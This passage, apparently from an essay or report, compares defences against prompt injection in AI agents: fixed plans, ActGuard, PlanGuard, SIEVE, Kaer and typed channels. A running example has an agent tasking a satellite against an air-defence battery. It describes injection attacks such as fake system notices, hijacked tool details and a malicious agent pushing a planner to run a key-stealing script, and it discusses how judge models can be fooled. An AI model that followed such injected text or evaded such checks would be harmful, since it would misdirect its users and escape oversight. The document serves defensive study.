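                 reports, answer=TEXT)

if verify_hypothesis(finding, "The battery is at Site A") == "OK":
    fill_request(place="Site A", sensor="imaging satellite")
elif verify_hypothesis(finding, "The battery is at Site B") == "OK":
    fill_request(place="Site B", sensor="imaging satellite")
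else:
    fill_request(place="Sector 4", sensor="wide-area radar")
```

If the reports still place the battery at Site A, the program requests another look there. If the reader's answer follows the intercepted message, the first test fails, the second succeeds, and the program requests a look at Site B. If the reports show only that Site A is empty, both tests fail and the program requests a radar search of the whole sector.

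The planner, not the reader, supplies the places in this program. In the fixed program, a hostile message could put any grid reference into the form. Here it can only select one of three requests that the planner wrote. A false message could still divert the satellite to Site B, but not to an empty field of the enemy's choosing.

The second branch could also search for another source on Site B, as a careful analyst would. If no other source agrees, the program could request both sites. This adds a test to one branch and leaves the other two unchanged.

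The order of the tests can affect the outcome when it shouldn't. A summary that mentions both the older reports on Site A and the new intercept about Site B might satisfy the first test, and the program would then never run the second. A good planner would have the reader return only the most recent position, or write a separate branch for conflicting reports, but it has to do so before seeing any reports.

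### The event nobody listed

Suppose a genuine report places the battery at a rail yard, where its crew is loading it onto a train that leaves that night. Neither guess fits, so the program runs its last branch and requests a radar search of Sector 4. That is a tolerable default, but an analyst would find out where the railway leads and request coverage of a bridge or the far station. The program can't do any of this because those steps weren't written into it.

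A report that the battery has split up, with its radar still at Site A and its launchers at Site B, could do more harm. The statement "The battery is at Site A" would then be half true, and the model that compares guesses with findings may accept it. If it does, the program requests another picture of Site A and finishes normally while the launchers go unwatched. The fallback runs only when the model finds no matching guess, so it would not catch this error.

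A planner who knows this story can add a branch for a split battery, but other unforeseen cases will still arise. Xiang and colleagues make this objection to contingency plans and extend it to the rules on what an agent may do. Nobody can say in advance which files a coding agent will need to read, change or run while debugging. The permissions therefore have to change along with the plan, and even a branch that the planner foresaw is useless if the permissions block its steps.

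Military doctrine partly supports the objection. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Planning* advises that where uncertainty is high, plans should generally be "broad, loosely coupled, and highly flexible", and it favours modular plans "that are easily repaired". A NOVA program can be flexible by having many branches, but nobody can repair it while it runs. The Army also has a procedure for situations that depart from the order during execution, the rapid decision-making and synchronization process, which it would not need if it expected its branches to cover everything. The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)* lists this procedure alongside the Army's deliberate planning method.

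### Would a better planner foresee more?

Foerster and colleagues reply that planning ahead is a skill that planners are getting better at. They tested nine planners on the 17-task sample. Within five attempts, the best, GPT-5, solved 12 tasks, while the two weakest solved 4 each. The weaker planners left out fallbacks for unexpected screens or lacked a workable strategy for complicated applications. Changing the model that reads the screen made little difference. They conclude that stronger reasoning models will make such planning more useful without any change to the security design. All nine planners date from 2025, so current models may already do better.

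The team also proposes writing several plans at once and merging them into one "super-plan", which is possible because no plan depends on how an earlier one failed. Their data give this some support, as three NOVA plans for the same task had only about 4 per cent of their possible paths in common, so each seems to cover contingencies missing from the others. But two paths count as different even if they differ by a single tool call, so some of the variety must be trivial. A merged plan would also be longer and harder to check.

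These results are good evidence that better planners foresee more on ordinary software. How far this holds for staff work can only be inferred, and there are reasons for caution. The screen-reading model had already solved all 17 tasks without isolation, so they tend to be easier. Success within five attempts also assumes that someone can try again and recognise the right result, whereas a collection manager with one satellite pass has only one attempt.

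The team acknowledges that no planner can write the necessary sequence of steps if that sequence is in untrusted data the planner can't read. Following a lead in intelligence work often poses this problem, for instance when one report refers to another, or when an intercept names an unknown unit and the next search depends on that name.

Website designers may confuse an agent, but they seldom try to do something its planner has failed to list, whereas an enemy has every reason to. Foerster and colleagues assume an attacker who can roughly predict the plan, and they note that many planners solve problems in similar ways and become more predictable when their standing instructions are detailed. The shared routines that keep the number of branches manageable therefore also help an opponent predict the plan. If the enemy commander knows the other side watches Site A and Site B, he will prefer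 the rail yard. A better planner may add the rail yard to its list, but the enemy can then look for a place that isn't on it.

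## Replanning on everything read, with a check on each action

An agent that could replan after reading about the rail yard could follow the railway as an analyst would, even if nobody had planned for trains that morning. Some researchers would let an agent read everything and change its remaining steps any number of times, but would require each action to pass a check before it takes effect.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActGuard* that the right next action depends on tool results that don't exist when the task begins. A plan fixed at the start therefore drifts away from the task, and a fixed list of permitted tools blocks steps the agent turns out to need. If nobody can predict the steps, security checks have to happen as the agent works.

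They tried to measure how hard the prediction is by having three models predict the whole course of a task at the start and, separately, only the next tool, updating after every result. The whole-task predictions matched what happened 16 per cent of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and about 10 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The step-by-step predictions scored 72, 66 and 59 per cent. The comparison favours step-by-step prediction, which can name up to three tools and needs only one to be right. An agent that left its predicted route might also have finished the task by staying on it. Even so, the whole-task scores are low enough to be a problem for fixing the route in advance.

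Military planners would also argue from tempo, the speed at which a force decides and acts compared with its enemy. The Department of War's January strategy calls for agents for "AI-enabled battle management and decision support". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes that month's memoranda as a "wartime-speed" agenda. On its web page about the strategy's projects, the department promises that one of them, Open Arsenal, will turn intelligence into weapons in "hours, not years".

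Applying this to replanning is an inference. In a kill chain, each stage depends on the results of the previous one. If the agent hands the task back whenever the battery turns up at an unlisted location, the staff loses minutes, and the battery's crew may need only a few minutes to leave.

### How the ordinary loop replans

Del Rosario and colleagues describe the usual design. After each step, the software calls a language model again and shows it the original objective, the original plan, and every completed step with its result. The model then keeps the plan, writes a new one, or declares the task finished.

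Replanning helps when a call fails. A plain agent can get stuck repeating the failed call because it plans only one step ahead, while a planner with the whole record can try another tool or rewrite the later steps. In the battery example, the planner would read the rail yard report, drop the request for another look at Site A, and add three steps: find the railway line on a map, look up the departure time, and request coverage of the far station.

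The record also contains whatever outsiders have put in the tool results, so one successful injection can change every remaining step. The loop therefore lacks control-flow integrity, and the agent's safety depends on the check before each action.

### Auditing departures from the expected step

In ActGuard, each time the agent chooses an action, it also names one to three tools it might use next. It leaves out details such as addresses, which depend on the result it is waiting for. The agent can still use other tools, but a mismatch makes ActGuard examine the cause more closely.

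Suppose the agent has opened the reports and predicts that it will search again or fill in the request form, but then proposes to cancel coverage of Site A. It may have a good reason, or the intercepted message may have contained the fake system notice. ActGuard divides everything the agent has read from outside into passages of 80 to 180 characters and picks the five most closely related to the proposed action. It then estimates how much each passage pushed the agent towards that action. The score for a passage *s* is:

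Δ(*s*) = (1/|*f*|) · log [P(*f*) / P(*f* without *s*)] − (1/|*g*|) · log [P(*g*) / P(*g* without *s*)]

*f* is the proposed tool and *g* is the most likely of the predicted tools. P(*f*) is the probability that a small language model, given the request and the record, would name *f*, and P(*f* without *s*) is that probability after ActGuard blanks out the passage *s*. Dividing by |*f*|, the number of word fragments in the tool's name, keeps long names from distorting the comparison.

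For example, suppose the names "cancel" and "search" are one fragment each. If removing the passage cuts the probability of "cancel" from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises that of "search" from 0.2 to 0.7, the score is log 6 − log (2/7), or about 3. Any passage that scores above zero goes to a verifier, a separate model that decides whether the passage is an injection.

If the agent proposes a tool it had predicted, ActGuard checks the details instead. It traces any addresses, links or commands in the action to the passages they came from, and sends those passages to the verifier as well. When Wang and colleagues removed this step, attack success on one group of tasks rose from 3 to 24.5 per cent. Much of the danger therefore comes from expected tools being used with the wrong details.

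The verifier, GPT-5-mini by default, receives the user's request, the proposed action, the suspect passages and all earlier tool results. If it confirms an injection, ActGuard blanks out only the offending passages and the agent chooses a new action, which goes through the same audit.

Wang and colleagues tested ActGuard on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with 60 ordinary tasks and 560 attack cases. AgentDyn's tasks are longer, and some of the outside material contains instructions the agent should follow.

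| Benchmark and agent model | Utility, no defence | Utility, ActGuard | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ActGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 48.3% | 51.1% | 2.1% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 26.7% | 14.1% | 2.3% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% | 60.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 0.4% |

The GPT-4o-mini results are impressive, but the Gemini result is odd, because a security check should not make an agent five times as capable. ActGuard also gives the agent new standing instructions to keep using tools until the task is complete and to ignore outside text that tries to change its goals. These instructions may account for some of the gain in both utility and security, but the researchers' tests of individual components don't isolate their effect.

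DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest of the three, resisted most of these attacks without help. ActGuard stopped the rest but lowered utility by ten points, or about six tasks in 60. In a separate comparison, the average time per task rose from 54 to 106 seconds. The extra minute would hardly matter to a collection manager, but it weakens the argument from tempo in fast-moving engagements.

In the battery example, ActGuard would probably catch the fake order to cancel coverage and let the agent follow the railway line, a new step that the fixed program could not take. But if the agent read a sentence that simply placed the battery at Site B, its request for Site B would go through whether or not the sentence was true. The agent would be using a tool it had predicted, and the verifier's instructions are to accept plain facts and details that the task needs.

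Xiang and colleagues suspect that in many settings an agent should stop relying on a document after finding an injection in it. ActGuard removes the injected passage and keeps the rest. An intelligence analyst who found a fake system notice in an enemy message would have strong evidence that the enemy wrote the message for a machine to read. The analyst would then doubt the message's claim about Site B, but an agent working from the cleaned record might not.

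### Checking against a plan made from the request

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, also let the agent read everything, but they judge its actions against a plan that untrusted data cannot influence. A separate planner sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a reference set, a list of the actions it expects the task to need, each with a tool and its details. The working agent then proposes actions, and PlanGuard checks each one in two stages:

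1. Ordinary software compares the action with the reference set. It approves an exact match and blocks any tool that isn't in the set. If the tool is in the set but the details differ, the action goes to the second stage.
2. A language model decides whether the difference is harmless, such as "last_week" written as "lastweek", or shows that someone has hijacked the action. It sees the request, the reference set, the action and the agent's stated reasoning, but not the documents the agent read.

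The test used InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 attack cases, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as both the agent and the checker. Gong and Deng told the undefended agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output, so that the model's own resistance to attacks wouldn't hide the effect of the defence. PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8 per cent to zero.

The first stage alone also reduced attack success to zero, but it blocked 27 per cent of legitimate actions in one half of the benchmark and 38 per cent in the other. Adding the second stage cut those false alarms to 1 and 3 per cent, or 1.49 per cent overall. The model judge in the second stage therefore made the system more usable, but these results don't show whether it can stop attacks, because the simple comparison in the first stage had already stopped them all.

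Gong and Deng report false alarms but not completed tasks, so their results can't show whether the agent could finish work that needs a change of plan. The design suggests that it sometimes couldn't, because the agent can reorder or repeat steps and change their details but can't use a tool missing from the reference set. After reading about the rail yard, it could propose another search of the report database, since the planner would have listed that tool. It couldn't use a railway timetable unless the planner had listed that too. In this respect PlanGuard is closer to a fixed plan than ActGuard is.

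The PlanGuard paper also acknowledges that its method can't check a detail found only in the untrusted material, such as the account number on an emailed bill. The battery's location is the same kind of detail. PlanGuard could confirm that the agent should be filling in a collection request, but it would have no independent grid reference to compare with the one on the form.

### When the judge reads the same text

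The main objection is that an injection may manipulate the check as well as the agent. Xiang and colleagues write that security researchers generally distrust using one language model to guard another for this reason. They raise the same concern about AgentArmor, a defence that blocks actions based on where their inputs came from. AgentArmor traces those inputs with a language model that reads raw text from the environment.

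ActGuard's verifier also reads raw tool results. Wang and colleagues reply that it receives them as material to examine, separate from its own instructions, and that an attack aimed directly at the verifier did not raise the attack success rate. That is some evidence of robustness, but the verifier has only a learned tendency to treat the results and its instructions differently. Attacks adapted to the particular defence have defeated many such checks.

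PlanGuard's judge is better protected because it never sees the documents. But it does see the reasoning of an agent that has read them, which hostile text could shape. Gong and Deng argue that an attacker would struggle to pass a message to the judge through the details of an action, since tools reject badly formatted dates or account numbers. Their argument doesn't cover the agent's reasoning, which is free text.

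A judge can also fail without anyone manipulating it. Xiang and colleagues describe a developer asking a coding agent to investigate a bug report. The report includes instructions to download and run a program to reproduce the fault. Following them looks like part of the job, and human programmers do it too, but the program may steal passwords. A check on whether an action serves the user's request would probably approve running the program.

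In *SIEVE*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found this limit in their own system. The system uses ordinary software to approve actions that match a graph of expected steps, and sends only the doubtful ones to a model judge. They tested it with DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentLure, a benchmark whose attacks are disguised as legitimate task material. Attack success fell from 33.1 to 5.9 per cent, while utility fell only from 100 to 97.5 per cent.

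Nineteen attacks still succeeded. In every one, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, and the attacker had completely replaced the genuine instructions. In one case, a calendar entry contained an instruction to share a budget file with a stranger, and there was no authentic version of the entry to compare it with. Liang and colleagues conclude that the agent needs outside evidence to resolve such cases. Intelligence staff are often in a similar position, since a captured document may be entirely the enemy's work.

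### What a fallible check is worth

Xiang and colleagues accept that using a model for security decisions rules out a complete formal guarantee. They think the aim for a general-purpose agent should be to "make low-effort attacks unlikely to succeed and increase attacker cost". They point out that human assistants sometimes fall for phishing emails but don't obey orders from strangers' social media posts. An attacker who has to study the system and invest in each attempt is worse off than one who can paste a line into a web page.

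The SIEVE results give this some support. When Liang and colleagues gave an attacking model the judge's scoring rules and let it rewrite each attack once, its success rate rose only from 5.9 to 7.5 per cent, though a determined attacker would try more than once.

Making attacks take more effort offers less protection in war, because the likely attacker is a state with an intelligence service, and diverting one satellite pass away from an air-defence battery could justify months of preparation. The staff has some protection, since the enemy can't easily see which attempts worked. But military users now work with commercial models, and an enemy can probably buy access to similar ones and practise. How much harder a check makes an attack then depends mostly on how much of the system the enemy can reproduce, which none of these benchmarks measures.

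Xiang and colleagues would still use a model to judge changes of plan, because telling a sensible change from a hostile one usually takes an understanding of the task that fixed rules can't express. They would keep raw outside text away from the model and show it only a short, structured description of the proposed change.

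## Replanning through a short list of fixed reports

A planner can detect that its plan has failed without reading the text that caused the failure. If agents can report problems only with messages the designers wrote in advance, the planner can still revise the plan during execution, and an attacker cannot send it text of their own.

Xiang and colleagues argue for this kind of design. They hold that agents in changing surroundings must be able to revise both their plans and their permissions, and that a model should judge some of these revisions from a short, structured description. They also argue that people have to settle cases that would stay ambiguous even for a perfect model. For example, if a user asks for a summary of all "urgent" emails, only the user knows what counts as urgent.

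Changing an agent's permissions partway through is itself risky. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to post a comment on a GitLab issue, then asks it to summarise the issue. The second job needs different permissions, but by then the agent's record may contain untrusted text. Wiping the record is secure but loses what the agent had learned. They would prefer permission rules precise enough for software to work out how each addition changes what the agent can do overall.

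### Judging a proposed change

With the retired billing address, software can detect that the planner is proposing a different address, but not whether the new one serves the user's request or quietly adds another source of data. Xiang and colleagues would ask a model that is given the steps taken so far and the proposed change, but not the web page that prompted it.

They suggest two ways to control what outside text can do before it gets that far. In the first, the agent writes out each instruction it intends to follow, and software traces the instruction's origin by matching its wording against the user's request and the outside material. The system can then block every outside instruction or ask the user about each one. In the second, the system makes the agent predict, before opening a source, whether that source should contain instructions. For example, the "get started" page of a software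 library should contain instructions, but an intercepted enemy message should contain none meant for the agent.

In the other, a model writes a short checking program for a particular page. To find a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only a number from the matching table cell and ignore the paragraphs around it. A staff could similarly take a grid reference only from the position field of a standard report and ignore the free-text remarks, although an enemy who can forge the report can fill in that field too.

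Xiang and colleagues propose these methods without testing them. Their structured change can still contain text from outside sources. The new billing address comes from a web page, and a proposal to search for trains leaving the rail yard contains a place name that the enemy may have chosen.

### How Kaer reports a failure

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that keeps even those words from the planner. Kaer is for tasks that several agents share. An orchestrator, which is trusted software with a planner model attached, divides the user's request into subtasks, assigns each to one agent and passes results between the agents.

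The team assumes that any agent could be malicious. An agent that has obeyed an injected instruction would behave in much the same way, so the design should also limit how a poisoned document can affect the plan. Unlike the reader in CaMeL, Kaer's agents have tools. Their tool calls go through a gateway, also trusted software, which forwards a call only if it comes from the agent whose turn it is and uses a capability that the orchestrator granted for that subtask. Each agent sees its own instruction and inputs but not the user's full request or the rest of the plan.

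Kaer starts with a minimal plan and adds to it only when something fails. Mallick and colleagues think a plan covering every possible development would be either too complicated to analyse or permissive enough to let attacks through. They also reject writing new security rules at each step from what the agents have said, because attackers could then use hostile text to change the rules.

When an agent finishes, it reports success or failure. If it reports success, the orchestrator stores its output for the later subtasks that need it, and the planner sees none of it. If it reports failure, the agent has to name one or more conditions from a fixed list:

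| What went wrong | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Tools and limits | Temporary fault; access denied; no report before the timeout; time or call limit reached |
| The instruction | Ambiguous; wrong in some named detail; needs a capability the agent lacks; constraints that nothing can satisfy |
| The inputs | File or earlier result missing; input lacks a needed value; earlier result contradicted by evidence |
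| The finding | Information not found; result uncorroborated |

There are 13 conditions in total. An agent can report any of them except the timeout, which the gateway records when it receives no report. The gateway also adds a condition itself when it blocks a call or a tool breaks.

The planner receives each condition as a template with fixed wording and a suggested order of repairs. For "access denied", which covers paywalls and refused passwords, the template first suggests a new instruction that names another route or an archived copy. If that fails, it suggests different capabilities, then another agent, then an extra subtask that obtains the material some other way. The planner may ignore these suggestions. Besides the template, it receives only the user's request, the list of agents, the state of the plan and a record of its own earlier repairs, which lets it avoid repeating one that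 didn't work.

In one of the team's examples, a malicious coding agent deliberately fails its subtask. If agents can explain a failure in free text, the coder persuades the planner to run a planted script that sends secret access keys to an outside address. In Kaer, the coder can only name a condition, and the planner decides for itself where to get the missing data.

A failed agent also writes notes on the facts it established, their sources and where it stopped. The orchestrator returns these notes only to that agent, and only if it retries the subtask. A hostile sentence can therefore carry over from one attempt to the next, but it can't reach the planner or another agent through the notes.

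### Seven repairs and the rules for using them

A short list of reports would give little protection if the planner could write anything in response. Kaer lets the planner change the plan only through seven operators, which the orchestrator applies to a copy. The examples in the last column are invented for the battery task.

| Operator | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Re-execute | Runs a subtask again unchanged | Repeat a search after the report database times out |
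| Revise directive | Gives a subtask a new instruction | Search all of Sector 4 instead of Site A |
| Rescope | Changes a subtask's capabilities | Let the report agent open imagery |
| Reassign | Gives a subtask to another agent | Use the imagery agent instead |
| Insert | Adds a subtask | Look for a second source |
| Prune | Removes a subtask | Drop a search that no longer matters |
| Rewire | Adds or removes a dependency between subtasks | Pass the second source to the agent that fills in the form |

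No operator can alter a subtask that has already succeeded, or its output. The orchestrator then checks the repaired plan. Let *Aⱼ* be the agent for subtask *j* and *Cⱼ* the capabilities it receives. Every subtask must satisfy four rules:

- *Cⱼ* ⊆ *C*(*Aⱼ*): the agent offers every capability that the plan gives it.
- *Cⱼ* ⊆ *C_T* ∪ *Xⱼ*: the user allowed each capability, either for the whole task (*C_T*) or specifically for this subtask and agent (*Xⱼ*, empty at the start).
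- *Aⱼ* ∈ *AP*(*Aᵢ*), if subtask *j* uses the output of subtask *i*: the policy for agent *Aᵢ* lets its output go to agent *Aⱼ*.
- Some later subtask uses the output of subtask *j*, unless *j* is the last one.

Because of the last rule, the templates usually suggest inserting and rewiring together. Nothing depends on a newly inserted subtask, so the orchestrator would reject the plan until the planner connected the subtask's output to a later step.

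If a repair needs a capability outside the user's original list, the orchestrator asks the user. Permission covers one subtask and one agent, so a replacement agent doesn't inherit it. A refusal cancels the repair, and the planner can't propose it again for the same failure. A collection manager would answer a specific question, such as whether the report agent may also open a railway timetable, instead of approving a program with forty branches. But the planner couldn't give much of a reason for asking, because it has only the condition the agent named.

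The repair budget is the fixed number of failures for which the orchestrator will request a repair during a task. Once the budget runs out, the orchestrator ends the task without an answer. A separate limit applies to consecutive invalid repairs. Together, the two limits stop a malicious agent from keeping the system in an endless loop of failures.

On the team's own benchmark, Kaer blocked more attacks than both rival systems, though the undefended rival completed more ordinary tasks. Most of the attacks that got through were in the outputs of subtasks that agents had reported as successful. The planner never reads these outputs, and the basic version of Kaer doesn't check them.

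### How much an attacker can say

Mallick and colleagues argue that the size of the vocabulary limits an agent's influence over the planner, but they don't quantify this limit. Research on leaks of secret data offers a way to measure it. *NIFuzz* (2025) uses the term "channel capacity" for the most that an observer can learn about a secret from one run of a program. For a program without randomness, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs the secret could produce. Such a program with four possible outputs leaks at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

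The same arithmetic applies in the other direction, from hostile text to the planner. An agent that names one condition chooses among 12, so its report carries at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. If it may name any combination of conditions, it has 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 choices, and the report carries at most just under 12 bits. Counting silence and a report of success as two more choices barely changes either figure.

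Twelve bits can encode very little text. Three letters allow 26³ = 17,576 combinations, more than four times as many as a full Kaer report. A sentence of 100 letters and spaces can carry about 475 bits. Even a six-figure grid reference, which has a million possible values, needs about 20 bits. An attacker could spread a message over several failures at up to 12 bits each, so a limit of five failures would allow up to 60 bits. But the planner has no code for turning failure reports into words or places, so it could not decode a grid reference sent this way.

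Capacity measures how many choices the attacker has, but a single bit can matter a lot if it determines whether the satellite keeps watching Site A. The templates' suggestions also matter, because an agent could try to get access to another agent's output by reporting a missing input, which might lead the planner to connect the two.

Askarov and Myers proposed a related measure in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011). Their "attacker impact" is, roughly, the set of attacks that would all lead to the same trusted events. A smaller set means a more powerful attacker, because small changes to the attack change those events. In Kaer the sets are very large, because thousands of differently worded injections may all reach the planner as the same report, "information not found".

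### Letting more through

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system whose planner can request more than a reason for failure. FIDES hides untrusted results in variables and queries them through a reader, much as CaMeL does, but it lets the planner see trusted results. It labels each answer with its type as well as its origin. The types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text.

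A policy can use these labels to let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence an important action while barring free text from the same source, because a yes-or-no answer gives outsiders control of only one bit. Costa and colleagues describe this as an escape hatch from the strict rule that untrusted data must never affect such actions.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let four types of data reach the planner: whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the developer has vetted. None of these can express an instruction. In their shopping agent, a reader turns each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The planner receives the median scores, so a single hostile review can barely change them.

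Their bug-fixing agent shows how much detail such types can convey. The reader examines the bug report and returns one of 52 kinds of bug, the likely size of the repair, and a list of suspect places in the code. Each place is given as a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "region suspected to contain the bug". A planner uses this to write several repair plans. A judge that has read the hostile report picks the best plan but can return only its number.

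These designs differ mainly in how many distinct messages they let through:

| What reaches the planner | Possible messages | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES: a yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 |
| Kaer: one condition | 12 | 3.6 |
| Bug-fixing agent: the kind of bug | 52 | 5.7 |
| Shopping agent: two scores for one review | 121 | 6.9 |
| Kaer: any combination of conditions | 4,095 | 12 |
| A six-figure grid reference, sent as a number | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
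| 100 letters and spaces of free text | 27¹⁰⁰ | 475 |

Costa and colleagues give the one-bit figure, and the others follow by the same calculation. A whole number with no upper limit has no limit on how much information it can carry, and a long list of numbers could spell out a text. Jacob and colleagues therefore cap the length of lists. They also needed considerable trial and error to find the right fields for the bug-fixing task, and a staff would have to repeat that work for each kind of question it wanted its agents to answer.

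### The battery report that names no place

In the battery example, suppose the collection manager allows Kaer's agents to search reports, open imagery reports and fill in the form. The planner writes one subtask for a report agent, to confirm from the newest reports that the battery is at Site A, and another for a form agent, to prepare the collection request from the result.

The report agent reads the intercepted message that places the battery at Site B. If it reports success and mentions the message in its output, the form agent may enter Site B in the request. The planner gets no new information and leaves the plan unchanged, so the result is a changed value, as in the fixed program.

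If the agent instead concludes that it can't confirm the battery's position, it reports failure. The planner receives only "Information not found", without the claim that the battery moved to Site B. The template suggests trying a narrower target or a different source, then adding a subtask to locate the source. The planner might add a step that neither the original plan nor its branches included, such as checking the latest imagery reports on Site A and passing the result to the form agent. But it can't add a search for older reporting on Site B, because it doesn't know that anyone has mentioned Site B.

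Several of the team's test tasks fail for the same reason. In one, the user asks for a company's quarterly revenue, which appears only on a web page for investors. When the team let failed agents explain themselves in free text, the planner could finish such tasks if the report named the location, but attackers could also use these explanations to steer repairs to the plan.

A planner can sometimes avoid the problem by writing a broader instruction, such as "find where the newest reports place the battery, then look for another source on that place". The report agent could then search for Site B itself. But within its subtask the agent works as an ordinary loop, and Kaer limits only which tools it can use. Mallick and colleagues exclude misuse of permitted tools from the attacks Kaer is meant to stop. Broader instructions therefore move more of the replanning into the subtask, where hostile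 text can influence it.

### Endorsement by a second source or a grade

Kaer, FIDES and the typed fields all rely on endorsement, the decision to treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted. They endorse data by narrowing it to a few possible values. Endorsement can also follow a check on the data, and intelligence staffs already make such checks. None of these teams discusses military reporting, so what follows is an inference about how their methods might apply to it.

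The simplest check is corroboration. Suppose a reader chooses one of five answers for where each report places the battery: Site A, Site B, elsewhere in Sector 4, outside the sector, or not stated. Ordinary software then compares the answers and passes a location to the planner only if two different kinds of source agree, such as an intercept and a radar image. Each answer still carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits, but the planner can now learn that Site B matters and add steps for it. To exploit this, the enemy would have to send the false message and also put something at Site B that looks like a battery on radar.

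The software must take each report's origin from the collecting system's own records, because a hostile text can claim any origin. It must also recognise copies, since an intercept that appears in the database both as a transcript and as a quotation in a daily summary is still one source. Kaer's "result uncorroborated" condition covers only part of this. Through it, the planner learns that the agent has a candidate answer but hasn't completed a check that the instruction required, and receives a suggestion to add a subtask for that check. The planner still doesn't see the candidate answer.

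If the intercept is true but no radar pass can corroborate it until evening, the agent will keep treating Site A as the battery's position all day.

Analysts in NATO countries also grade their reports, usually with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a digit from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. F means that reliability cannot be judged, and 6 means the same for credibility. The 36 possible grades carry at most 5.2 bits, so a planner could see the grade without risk of injection. A headquarters could let a report change the plan only if its grade is B2 or better, meaning at least a usually reliable source and probably true information.

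This check's value depends on who assigns the grade. If a reader model does it after reading the report, an injected sentence can argue for a high one. If an analyst graded the report before the agent saw it, the enemy would have to deceive the analyst instead. Intercepts are a problem in either case, because an enemy headquarters may earn a good letter after months of accurate messages, and the enemy could build that record deliberately by sending accurate but unimportant ones. The planner would therefore still need the rule about two kinds of source for reports with high grades.

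## Leaving every change of plan to people

If an analyst's grade decides whether a report may change the plan, a person already controls part of the change. The simplest extension is to let people control the rest. The agent does the work its plan covers, and when the plan no longer fits, it stops and hands the task back. Under a stricter version, for work that can end in a strike, an agent shouldn't combine reports into a picture of the enemy or manage a battle at all, because the officer who gets the task back would have too little left to judge.

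### A stop in the battery program

An agent hands a task back only if something in its program detects that the plan has stopped fitting. In the four-statement battery program, the grid reference for Site B went straight into the form because no line compared it with Site A. A planner who wanted the agent to stop would add a test after the reader's answer:

```
if not near(position, "Site A"):
    stop_and_ask(collection_manager, show=reports)
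```

The collection manager then opens the intercept and decides whether to cover Site B, both sites or neither. A report that places the battery at the rail yard triggers the same stop, so the planner needs a single test to catch all unexpected locations instead of a branch for each. A person makes the open-ended decisions that the contingency plan couldn't handle.

The test still depends on a reader exposed to hostile text. An injected line could make the reader return Site A's grid reference, and the program would then finish without stopping. An enemy could also cause too many stops. Twenty messages that place the battery in twenty places might take up an hour of the manager's time, even if he believes none of them. Kaer's repair budget prevents endless failures in software, and a headquarters would need a similar limit on interruptions.

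### Four features that move judgment into the machine

Davidovic (2026), who works on the ethics of military AI, argues for the stricter version in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* Her main concern is data fusion, which combines sensor feeds, intercepts and human reports into a single picture.

Her running example is Lattice, a command platform from the company Anduril that connects thousands of sensors and weapons and can recommend actions such as sending a drone for a closer look. She knows of no public evidence that a language model runs it, but considers what such a platform could do if one did. Programmers of older systems had to anticipate what the commander would care about, whereas a commander could tell a language model midway through an operation that one of the trucks may be carrying a hostage. The agent could then search every camera for a scrap of blue matching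 the hostage's clothes.

Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents useful, and argues that the same features take judgment away from people.

| Feature | What an agent can do with it | What people lose, in Davidovic's view |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Task another sensor, or proceed with less certainty, without going back to the operator | The decision on when the evidence is sufficient and when to ask a person |
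| Interpretation | Weigh a drone video of four vehicles against a patrol's report of a "small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request | A clear account of how the evidence led to the conclusion |
| Goal-directedness | Turn "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller goals, and reorder them when a new radar track appears | Control over what the commander's order means in practice |
| Dynamic memory | Raise a threat rating because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush | The ability to tell a mistake from something the agent knew and the operator didn't |

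She describes these losses as a transfer of two kinds of authority. Normative authority is the right and power to make choices with moral or legal weight. Epistemic authority is the right, and in her usage the duty, to form the beliefs behind those choices. An agent that decides when it has seen enough takes over some of both. She doubts that explicit code for when to consult a person would solve this, because a language model would still interpret the code.

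That last claim doesn't hold for every design. In CaMeL, ordinary software runs the program and applies the policies, so no model can reinterpret an instruction to stop. A fixed plan also removes most of the agent's initiative and its freedom to reorder goals, though the reader still has to interpret five conflicting reports. Davidovic's argument therefore applies most strongly to agents that replan freely, but it also applies to a fixed-plan agent wherever the reader's answer determines the outcome.

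### Whether a final decision is enough

Governments and scholars want human judgment in the use of force for different reasons, including safety, accountability, human dignity and stable institutions. Davidovic proposes a minimum that she thinks all these goals require. A person's judgment must be a key part of the explanation, in ordinary language, of why an outcome happened. Why a force struck one target and not another usually depends on the intelligence and how it is combined. If an agent combined it, she concludes, human judgment has no real effect in that part of the kill chain.

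Davidovic considers three objections. One is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent. She agrees that people needn't decide every step. But when an agent sets its own sub-goals and adapts them to its memory, she argues, so much happens between intention and result that neither the developer's intent nor the commander's can explain the result.

Another objection is that people can supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this seriously, because real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgment. But she thinks no person could follow so many decisions in real time, so another AI system would have to monitor the agent. People would then judge whether the second system works properly, and nobody would judge whether a particular truck is a lawful target. She leaves open whether that kind of oversight could be sufficient.

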